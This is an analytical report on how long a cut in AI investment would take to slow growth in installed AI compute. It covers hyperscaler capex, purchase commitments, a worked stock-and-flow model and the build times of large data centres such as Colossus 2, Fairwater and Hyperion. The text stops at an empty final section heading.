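# How long a cut in AI investment takes to slow AI computing power, and how much growth is already committed

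## How spending becomes computing power

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for artificial intelligence. Developers need it to train models, run experiments and answer users' requests. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak processing rate of a single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The installed stock is all the AI compute in working order on a given date. Additions are the compute that companies bring into service during a given year or quarter.

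Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly chips, servers, data centres and power equipment. Most AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and rely heavily on debt. The frontier developers, which train the most capable models, either rent computing power from these companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or belong to one, as Google DeepMind does.

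In October 2026 the market researcher TrendForce forecast that capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies would reach $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and pass $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). If these companies cut their spending tomorrow, new compute would still keep arriving for some time, because every purchase has a lead time, the interval between the decision to buy or build something and the day it can be used.

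### From budget to working chip

Managers first set a budget for the coming year or more. Listed companies give investors a figure for this spending, called guidance, and revise it each quarter. Amazon's guidance for 2026 is about $220 billion. At this stage, a company may not have signed any contracts with suppliers, and the planned spending does not yet appear in its accounts.

The company then needs somewhere to put the chips. It buys or leases land and either contracts with a utility for electricity or arranges its own generation. This step uses little of the money but takes a good deal of the time. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), describes a widening gap between spending and the arrival of working capacity. It attributes the gap to queues for grid connections, slow permits, scarce specialist labour and long waits for transformers, switchgear and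 turbines.

Chip orders can come later, since chips generally take less time to obtain than a powered building. An order creates a purchase commitment, a contract to buy goods or services that the supplier has not yet delivered. During construction, factories make the processors and memory, and server makers such as Dell assemble them into racks. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them using satellite images and permits.

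When the racks reach the site, technicians still have to connect them to power, cooling and the network. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had cut this "dock-to-live" time for new GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, by nearly half in its largest regions over the previous fiscal year. A lack of buildings can also delay this step. In October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power for its chips for the past few years, but not really short of chips, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. A chip therefore counts as AI compute here only once it is installed and powered.

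The last link in the chain is first use, when a frontier developer decides whether to use new chips for experiments, for serving customers, or to add to its training compute, the total processing that goes into training a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A cut in capex has to pass through every link before it changes the training of a new model, and even then the developer can protect training by taking chips from other uses.

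How a dollar is divided between these steps affects how quickly a company can stop spending it. Lee and Greenbaum assume $80,500 for each Nvidia Rubin processor, including its share of the server, $15 million per megawatt of data centre and $2,500 per kilowatt of new power supply. If each processor needs 3 kilowatts, plus a fifth more for cooling and other overheads, about 56 cents of each dollar goes to chips and servers, 38 cents to the building and 6 cents to power supply. Company accounts show a slightly larger share going to chips. Alphabet put about 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, according to its results call, quoted in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Microsoft put about two thirds of its investment in the previous quarter into short-lived assets, mainly processors.

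### What the published figure records

Companies generally record an asset as capex when they receive it, when they pay for it, or when a finance lease on it begins (a long lease that accounting rules treat much like a purchase). They made the decision to spend a few months to several years earlier. They report their results about four weeks after the quarter ends.

In the quarter to 31 July 2026, Dell took $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers, recognised $16.4 billion of AI server revenue and ended with a backlog of $95 billion, EconoTimes reports. At that quarter's rate of revenue, Dell would need almost six quarters to clear the backlog if it took no new orders. It would probably take less time, since Dell's AI server revenue had doubled in a year and customers may cancel. Even so, if Dell's customers stopped ordering altogether, their published capex might hold up, or even rise, for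 several quarters.

Leasing can make the interval much longer. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns a 20% share of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying to lease the Texas project in 2028 and the Louisiana project in 2029. Most of the cost will therefore reach Meta's accounts years after it decided to lease them.

Capex guidance may also fall without a decision to buy less, as Microsoft's guidance for 2026 did twice. In May it stood at $190 billion, of which TrendForce (2026) attributed roughly $25 billion to higher component prices. In July Microsoft lowered it to about $175 billion because it had lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. That accounting change turns many future leases from finance leases, which count as capex, into operating leases, which do not. Microsoft said its investment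 plans were otherwise unchanged. In October it lowered the guidance again, to $170 billion. Quarterly capex had been $45.2 billion, against the company's own forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Outside suppliers of computing capacity were late, and some contracts slipped into the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Hood said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The October revision meant that some compute would arrive later, but the July one had no effect on compute.

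Prices also distort the figure. TrendForce expects the value of AI servers sold to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, but shipments to grow by only about 36%. The average server would then cost some 40% more. Part of that increase pays for more powerful machines, so shipments don't measure compute either, but part is inflation, above all in memory. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM, the main working memory, were on course to rise by about 270% during 2026. The 68% in the title, a TrendForce estimate, is hard to believe. It implies about $880 billion of memory spending out of the $1.3 trillion of capex that TrendForce then expected for 2027. The firm's October figures imply world server sales of around $1.1 trillion, which would leave very little for processors. Even so, capex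 growth clearly overstates growth in compute at present, and if memory became cheap again, capex could fall with no loss of compute.

Some component makers, however, now want payment in advance, which was one of TrendForce's reasons for raising its 2027 forecast. As a result, a little of today's spending will take longer than usual to become computing power.

### Committed compute and its three grades

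Committed compute is the AI compute that would still arrive, or remain, if nobody made any new spending decisions from today on. It has three grades, based on how easily the owner could back out.

Installed compute is the most firmly committed, because the owner has already spent the money and would lose working capacity by switching it off. Alphabet depreciates servers over six years, and Lee and Greenbaum observe that rents for Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips are high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. They add that the present shortage may partly explain this, so the estimate might not hold in a glut.

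The next stage is compute that is physically under way, which includes chips being made or waiting to be installed and data centers under construction. A company that stops at this stage has paid for something it cannot use, so it has a strong reason to finish, though it still might not. Neither the building nor the chips add compute alone, because somebody has to buy chips to fill the building and there has to be power to run them.

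The weakest grade, contracted only, covers purchase commitments on which the supplier has not started work and leases not yet commenced, meaning signed leases whose building or equipment the landlord has not yet handed over, so payments have not begun. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases not yet commenced and other obligations. Together these come to about $1.08 trillion, stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is more than five times the company's expected capex for the year. The total does not guarantee five years of growth in compute, because it includes energy and inventory, some of Alphabet's inventory is for systems it sells to others, and the parties to a contract can renegotiate it.

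Budgets and guidance do not belong to any of the three grades. When Amazon tells investors that it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, it is stating an intention, and only the spending already under contract is committed.

Hood said in July that Microsoft keeps a lot of freedom to cut back. Asked by an analyst how the company would protect itself against overbuilding, she said it would slow its purchases of processors, which are the largest part of the cost and have relatively short lead times, and could also change the timing of much of its construction. If she is right, the hyperscalers commit early to land and shells and late to the chips that do the computing, so less compute is committed than the building sites suggest. But she was reassuring shareholders, and in a seller's market a buyer gives up some of this freedom by paying in advance for scarce memory or signing for several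 years of supply to be sure of getting any.

### Four kinds of cut

A "cut" in AI investment can mean several different things. The mildest is slower growth, where spending still rises but by a smaller percentage than before. If spending is flat, companies would still add compute each year, and possibly more each year, because price-performance, the AI compute that a dollar of chip spending buys, has improved by roughly 30% a year. If spending falls, companies spend fewer dollars than the year before. The most extreme cut is a complete stop to new orders, where companies finish only what they have already begun or contracted for. Nobody forecasts this, but it is the case used to define committed compute.

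Most of the gloomy forecasts of 2026 predict that spending will keep growing, but more slowly. In July the bank UBS expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 76% in 2026, to $673 billion, then by 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Growth of 6% would be a shock to suppliers used to sales nearly doubling, but capex would still reach about $841 billion in 2027 and $892 billion in 2028, a third more than in 2026. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* cites a consensus forecast that capex will rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to about $2 trillion in 2030, or some 19% a year. Even Bloomberg Intelligence's downgraded forecast of December 2026 has capex growing by about 40% in 2027 and by high single digits in 2028, according to *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), from the Chinese site 中财网.

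TrendForce's forecast of 60% spending growth in 2027 is also a slowdown, from 106% in 2026. On a base of $957 billion, though, it would add more than $500 billion, slightly more than the nine companies added in 2026.

Spending forecasts have been too low for some time. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (October 2025) forecast just over half of what the firm expects now, though it covered eight companies rather than nine. The UBS figure for 2026 also already looks low, because by October the guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone totalled between $720 billion and $740 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, and all four signalled more for 2027. This record is a reason to doubt the 6%. It is weaker evidence about a turning point, since forecasts that lag behind rising spending may well also lag when spending falls.

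Companies rarely announce that they expect capex to fall, but Oracle did in October 2026. It told investors that it expects capex to decrease in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in mid-2028, and free cash flow to exceed $30 billion that year (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*). Its shares rose by as much as 13% on the news.

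## The arithmetic: what happens to installed compute when spending stops growing

The cuts described above differ in depth, but the same bookkeeping applies to all of them. The compute in working order at the end of a year equals the amount a year earlier, minus whatever owners retired in the meantime, plus whatever earlier spending has now brought into service:

S(t) = S(t − 1) − R(t) + I(t − L) × P(t − L)

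Here S(t) is the installed stock at the end of year t, in H100e. R(t) is retirements, the compute that breaks down or that owners switch off for good during the year. L is the lag in years between spending on chips and using them. I(t − L) is what companies spent on chips L years earlier, and P(t − L) is price-performance at that time, in H100e per dollar, so multiplying the two gives the compute added in year t.

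L depends on what counts as spending. For committed compute, it should be measured from the order rather than from the later entry in capex, because a cut would stop new orders. The equation also leaves out any wait for a powered building after the chips arrive, which would make the lag longer.

### What the sales record shows

No official body counts the world's AI chips, and the best public estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers the largest designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It estimates the number of chips from Nvidia, the largest, by dividing reported revenue by estimated prices. It then converts every chip into H100e by its peak rate of 8-bit operations, low-precision arithmetic that developers now widely use to train and run models.

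Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since chips take a quarter or two to enter service after they are sold. The total tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of all the AI compute ever sold was sold that year.

Additions to installed compute have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At that pace they double every nine months. An older Epoch AI estimate, 3.3 times a year since 2022, is higher because it includes the rush for H100s that followed the release of ChatGPT. Growth has remained fast in 2026. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of them between its second and third quarters, to 2 million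 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more compute in one quarter than the designers in Epoch AI's data sold in 2022 and 2023 combined.

Some of the data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that it may also be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recognised any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. A spending cut would be hard to spot early in these figures for the same reason, since additions dip and jump whenever a new generation replaces the old one.

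The estimates are rough, with most of the 90% confidence intervals spanning a factor of about two. One good check on them is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Errors of this size matter less for growth rates than for totals, provided they stay about the same from year to year.

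The choice of unit can matter more. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6 times. H100e therefore understates how much more work the newest chips can do for users.

### A worked example

Suppose the installed stock is 100 units, 60 of which arrived in the past year, and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 each year. The 60 follows from the growth rate. When additions grow by a factor of 2.5 every year, so does the stock, and the latest year's additions always make up 60% of it. For now, the example leaves out retirements and any lag.

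Each year, companies get 1.3 times as much compute for the same money as the year before. If spending stays flat, they add 78 units in the first year, 101 in the second and 132 in the third, so the stock rises from 100 to 178, 279 and then 411. If they halve their spending once and hold it there, they add 39, 51 and 66 units, and the stock rises to 139, 190 and then 256. If they stop spending altogether, the stock stays at 100.

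Suppose that chips take a year from order to use, and that buyers and suppliers honour every order. Over the past year companies ordered 150 units, 2.5 times as many as they received, and those units will arrive whatever anyone decides today. The stock therefore reaches 250 after a year in every case, and the cases differ only after that. New units then make up the same share of the stock as at the start (150 of 250), so each case follows the same path as before, but a year later and 2.5 times larger.

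| Spending from today | Lag | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | None | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Flat | None | 178 | 279 | 411 |
| Halved once, then held | None | 139 | 190 | 256 |
| Full stop | None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flat | One year | 250 | 445 | 699 |
| Halved once, then held | One year | 250 | 348 | 474 |
| Full stop | One year | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Installed compute keeps rising under all of these cuts except the last, but its growth rate drops quickly. With flat spending and no lag, the stock quadruples in three years, to 411. Its annual growth falls from 150% to 78% in the first year, then to 57% and 47%, and keeps falling towards 30%, the rate at which chips improve. On the old trend, the stock would have reached 411 in about 18 months. If companies halve their spending, the stock grows about as much in three years as it did in one year before.

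If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as it did the year before, companies would have to cut spending by about 23% in a single year to keep the amount of compute they add from growing, because 0.77 times 1.3 is about 1. After a smaller cut, they would still add more compute than they did the year before.

Designers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. If sales grow 2.5 times again in 2026, they will reach about 33 million, and the total since 2022 will pass 50 million. Flat spending in 2027 would then buy about 43 million more. Even half that spending would buy about 21 million, roughly as much as designers had sold in total through the end of 2025.

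The forecasts of slower growth are milder than any of these cases. If chip spending rose 25% and then 6%, as on the UBS path, the stock in the example would grow by 98% in the first year and 68% in the second, even with no lag. Growth would slow sharply from 150%, but the stock would still more than triple in two years.

### How much more a dollar buys each year

The example's figure of 30% a year is cautious. It is close to the long-run rate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Epoch AI also divides the total performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. That measure of price-performance rose by 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Because it tracks what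 companies bought, it also rises when they switch from Nvidia's chips, which carry a high profit margin, to cheaper ones such as Google's.

Price-performance improved unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as Blackwell chips took over most of the spending. The effect of a freeze therefore depends heavily on its timing. In the example, companies that held their spending flat during a lull like that of 2023 would add 64 units the following year, while companies that did so just as a new generation of chips arrived might add 120.

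Growth in the compute added each year gives a rough test of the two rates of price-performance improvement. For annual additions to grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, chip spending has to grow by 92% a year if price-performance improves by 30%, but by only 68% if it improves by 49%. Hyperscaler capex grew by about 70% in 2025, which favours the 49% rate for that year. If capex grows by TrendForce's figure of 106% in 2026 and additions still grow by a factor of about 2.5, each dollar of capex will buy only about a fifth more compute than it did in 2025. The reasons probably include higher memory prices and spending on buildings that don't yet hold any chips.

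One source of past gains is also running out. Over the past decade developers learned to use shorter, less precise numbers, moving from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which lets chips do more operations per second. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. The 49% figure already adjusts for number length, so losing these gains would affect it less than the long-run trend.

A slump could instead lower chip prices, because sellers with high margins have room to cut them when demand weakens. The price of an H100 fell even during the boom, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. If buyers cut their budgets and sellers responded by lowering prices, purchases of compute would fall by less than spending. It is hard to guess how much less, because all the price data come from years when buyers were competing for chips.

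These rates all describe the chip alone, and a data centre also needs a building and a power supply. They are still a reasonable approximation for the whole data centre, because the cost of housing a unit of compute falls at roughly the same rate as the cost of the chip. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so each megawatt of building holds more compute.

### Retirement, now and later

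Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but so far this makes almost no difference. Its quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up to about 0.3 million H100e sold in 2022 and 1.3 million in 2023, together about 8% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Even if every chip from 2022 had been scrapped by then, the total would have been less than 2% smaller.

The evidence on how long chips last is thin. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, and its *AI Chip Sales* calls the exact figures controversial. Alphabet's depreciation schedule and the rental prices of older Nvidia chips suggest the upper half of that range, but companies choose depreciation schedules partly for accounting reasons. Most of today's stock is under two years old, so nobody has seen how well fleets this large hold up after five or six years.

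Chips stop being used for frontier training before they are retired. Epoch AI measured the time from the release of each leading chip design, starting with Nvidia's V100 in 2017, to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Because this period starts at a design's release, a company that buys chips two years later can expect only about two years of frontier training from them, though they may serve users for much longer.

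Suppose every chip in the example lasts exactly five years. If additions have been growing 2.5 times a year, the stock consists of 60 units from the past year, 24 from the year before, then about 10, 4 and 1.5 from the three years before that. (The remaining unit is more than five years old and has already been retired, so the stock starts at 99.) Owners will retire the oldest chips first, starting with 1.5 units next year, then 4, 10, 24 and 60 in the following years.

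Retirements are negligible while growth stays fast. The 1.5 units retired next year are 0.6% of a stock that has meanwhile grown to 247. Spending would have to fall by about 98% for the stock to shrink in that first year.

Replacement becomes a burden a few years after growth ends, when the large batches bought during the boom reach the end of their lives. With flat spending and no lag, owners retire 60 units in the fifth year, or 11% of the stock, and have to replace about that share every year from then on. If companies have halved their spending, the same 60 units are 20% of the stock, and replacing them takes more than half of that year's purchases. After a full stop, the stock falls from 99 units to 97, 94, 84, 60 and then zero in successive years, so it loses only about 5% in two years but nearly 40% in four.

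In a real fleet, some chips fail early and others run for longer than planned. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones would do more with the same electricity and floor space, but that reason disappears if no newer chips are coming. Breakdowns would still limit how long chips could run, but retirements would probably slow down when spending fell, which makes the assumption of a fixed lifespan too pessimistic for deep cuts.

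Installed compute would age even if none of it wore out. While compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the average unit is about 1.2 years old. That average would rise to 2 years after three years of flat spending, 2.4 years after three years at half the spending, and 4.2 years after three years of no spending. Developers have so far stopped using a chip design for frontier training at close to 4.2 years, but they did so because they could buy better chips, which they could not do three years after spending stopped.

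### Lag, price-performance and chip life compared

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the stock after three years as a multiple of the starting stock. The first row is the example with no lag, no retirements and price-performance rising by 30% a year.

| Assumption | Flat spending | Halved once, then held | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| One-year lag | 7.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
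| Two-year lag | 11.1 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| No gain in price-performance | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Price-performance up 49% a year | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Five-year chip life | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Three-year chip life | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 |

Apart from the depth of the cut, the lag has the largest effect on installed compute over three years. The stock keeps growing at the old rate during the lag, so each year of lag multiplies the committed stock by 2.5 and each quarter adds about 26%. A six-month error in the lag changes the result more than changing price-performance growth from 30% to 49% does. Once spending stops completely, price-performance has no effect, because nobody is buying.

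Price-performance matters more over longer periods because faster improvement compounds, while a lag gives a single boost. With flat spending and no retirements, installed compute with no lag and 49% annual price-performance gains would overtake installed compute with a one-year lag and 30% gains, but only in the seventh year. Chip life matters least unless the cut is deep or chips wear out after about three years. Shortening it from six years to five hardly changes the first three years of any case except a full stop in spending.

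The lag also delays recovery. If companies cut their orders for a year and then restored them, additions to installed compute would stay low for a year after the orders were restored. The effect of the cut on the installed stock would therefore become visible only after orders had recovered.

The lagged cases assume that companies take delivery of what they have ordered. If they stopped all new orders and cancelled half of those already placed, the stock would reach 175 after a year instead of 250. That is slightly less than it would reach with flat spending and no lag.

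## How long data centres and their power take to build

Each quarter of lag adds about 26% to the compute that a complete halt in investment would not prevent, so construction time matters a good deal. Outsiders can now track construction with satellite images and no longer have to rely on company announcements. The images can show the chillers or cooling towers, rows of backup generators and substation that a large AI data centre needs.

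Epoch AI keeps the main public record of these sites. In September 2026 it covered 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the share at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The record now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical capacity available to their computing hardware. Their total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is 20.4 GW.

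### How Epoch AI dates and measures a site

Construction time starts when land clearing becomes visible or a permit shows that work has begun. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, though clouds can hide the ground, and high-resolution images are much less frequent. If there is no other evidence of when a data centre began operating, Epoch AI assumes it did so 150 days after the roof was finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of that equipment before counting the data centre as operational.

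They estimate capacity mainly from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the cooling units and fans, measure their size, and compare them with the specifications of several hundred commercial products. The calculation is then short:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook dry condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of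 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between 700 and 1,400 MW.

Compute is harder to estimate than power. Unless a data centre's owner has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from the company's recent purchases, assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold, and calculates how many the site's power could support.

The 150-day rule looks optimistic for the largest sites. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the first building on a campus by the developer QTS had its roof and chillers in October 2025, but a year later Epoch AI still didn't count it as running. The first Fairwater building in Wisconsin had its cooling and generators in place by September 2025, and Microsoft announced that it was operational the following April.

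### Build times so far

The dates below come from Epoch AI's site records: *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The last column uses facility power. Where a record gives only IT power, facility power is that figure plus Epoch AI's standard overhead of 20% for hyperscalers and 40% for others.

| Site and chip owner | Clearing began | First operation | 1 GW of facility power |
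|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | By June 2026 (16 months) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months) |
| Madison, Mississippi (Amazon) | October 2023 | June 2025 (21 months) | Planned size is smaller |
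| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | April 2026 (33 months) | Due May 2028 (58 months) |

Colossus 2 is unusual because SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started with an existing building and put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. A campus built on empty land more typically takes 16 to 21 months to start operating and two years or more to reach a gigawatt. If companies stopped breaking ground today, the capacity due in 2027 would therefore hardly change, and the first losses would be in capacity due from about the spring of 2028.

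Developers decide to build before clearing begins. Crusoe filed for a local tax abatement in August 2024 for Goodnight, a campus it is developing with Google in the Texas panhandle, and clearing began there in May 2025, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Counted from that filing, the first building will have taken about 28 months. More than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data centre, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*).

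Forecasts for sites already well advanced have usually been a few months too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted when several sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. New Carlisle was due in January 2026 and did so by March. Colossus 2 was due in February and reached 1 GW between April and June. Abilene was due in July and probably reached it around the start of November. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was due in May 2026 but had only about 0.8 GW at the end of November, and on current plans it will not pass 1 GW until mid-2027.

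Even the newest "operational" dates are partly forecasts. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, last revised on 2 October, forecast that the site's IT power would rise to 676 MW on 30 November. On that day, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes to the database, recorded that increase. It is hard to know whether the chips are running until somebody photographs the site again.

### Waiting for power

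At Prometheus, Meta put up weatherproof tents faster than it could power them. Twelve tents in the north of the site looked complete by the end of August 2026, but none was running. Six were waiting for a gas plant due in November, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the other six to start until mid-2028, when another plant should be ready.

Hyperion, Meta's much larger campus in Louisiana, may have the same problem on a bigger scale. Land clearing began in December 2024, and three of its buildings were complete 21 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. The utility, Entergy, doesn't expect to finish the two gas plants next to the campus until the end of 2028, 27 months after that. Epoch AI uses that as the date by which all nine buildings should be running. Some could start sooner if Meta finds other power, but the example shows that the 150-day rule can be badly wrong when electricity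 is the bottleneck.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that grid connections take 7 to 10 years in several American metropolitan areas, which is why so many developers now generate their own power. The equipment they need to do so is also scarce. Most critical electrical items take more than a year to arrive. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines. Suppliers quote three to five years for one kind of bushing, a small part that manufacturers must have before they can deliver a large transformer. New factories won't help soon, since expanding production takes two to three years. A plant that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025, for example, should open in 2028.

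Permits and fuel supply can still delay a data centre's power after the equipment has been bought. Oracle's Stargate site in New Mexico, which is meant to serve OpenAI, was to run on gas turbines. The turbines could not get air permits in time, so in April 2026 Oracle applied to use fuel cells instead. The fuel cells also need gas, which requires a new pipeline. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the site to have no power before 2029.

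These waits weaken the link between spending and compute, whether spending rises or falls. A company that cuts its budget may lose no compute for two years at a site that is short of power anyway. If only some companies cut, other sites could even open sooner by using the turbines and transformers those companies give up.

### The largest sites due in 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. The next table lists the largest of these sites, with their capacity on the date shown. The compute figure for New Mexico comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and the other New Mexico figures come from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

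| Site | IT power now (MW) | Due | IT power when due (MW) | Compute when due (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 2027 | 1,776 | 2.1 |
| Goodnight, Texas (Google) | 0 | October 2027 | 1,006 | 2.0 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa (possibly Meta) | 0 | November 2027 | 1,133 | 2.3 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | March 2028 | 1,925 | 1.7 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | May 2028 | 2,263 | 4.5 |
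| Stargate Shackelford, Texas (Oracle) | 0 | Late 2028 | 1,400 | 3.6 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | 0 | Late 2028 | 1,750 | 4.6 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 0 | End of 2028 | 1,117 | 2.8 |

Goodnight's first building, of 103 MW, should open in mid-December 2026, and all six should be open by October 2027. Crusoe's filing gave September 2026 for the first building, but Epoch AI's *Goodnight* judged in July that the building would miss that date. At Cedar Rapids, three buildings with 448 MW are due by the end of 2026 and four more in November 2027, according to Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids*. Hyperion should reach 2,064 MW and 5.2 million H100e when the last gas plant opens at the end of 2029. That much compute is about a quarter of all that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

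Meta has bought about 1,400 acres next to the site, where Fortune (2026) saw work under way, and in July it announced an expansion to 5 GW. It has given no timetable for the expansion (Oladimeji, 2026, *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Center Campus To 5GW*), most of which is still an intention by the standard used here.

These projections have changed a lot within half a year. In June Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, but it now expects 2.8 million at the end of 2028. The Cedar Rapids projection for November 2027 has dropped from 3.5 million to under 2.3 million. Some revisions were upward, such as the one on 2 December, when Epoch AI raised its projection for Google's own Cedar Rapids site from 0.7 million to 2.5 million.

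### How much of the next two years' growth has begun

This is easiest to estimate in gigawatts, because analysts can observe power more directly than chips. By the end of 2028, the eight sites in the table would add about 9.7 GW of IT power. Three more Stargate sites, in Texas, Wisconsin and Michigan, would add nearly 3 GW, and the smaller sites that Epoch AI tracks would add perhaps another 2 or 3 GW. The total is about 15 GW, nearly as much as all the tracked sites have today.

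If compute kept growing 2.5 times a year and chips did 40% more computation per watt each year, power would have to grow about 1.8 times a year. That would take the tracked sites from 15.7 GW to about 50 GW by the end of 2028, an increase of 34 GW. The 15 GW already under construction is a little over two fifths of that increase. The share would be the same worldwide if the sites Epoch AI hasn't found are growing at a similar rate, which is uncertain.

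Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so flat spending buys roughly the same number of watts each year. If the tracked sites have been growing at the rate just described, they added about 7 GW in the past year, and two years of flat spending would add about 14 GW. The sites already under construction would therefore have room for nearly all the chips companies would buy if they kept spending flat until the end of 2028.

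This estimate assumes no delays. Sites with about 7 of the 15 GW are due to finish in the last months of 2028, and a six-month delay could reduce the share from two fifths to about a quarter. But a company that keeps spending could start construction in early 2027 and open its first buildings in 2028, so the estimate is not a forecast of what companies will build.

BloombergNEF, an energy research group, independently reached a figure of the same order. It counted 23.1 GW of data centre capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, including 15.9 GW in the United States (Arnold, 2026, *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*). The count covers 831 sites and includes data centres for ordinary computing, so it doesn't give the AI share.

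### The dispute over delayed and cancelled projects

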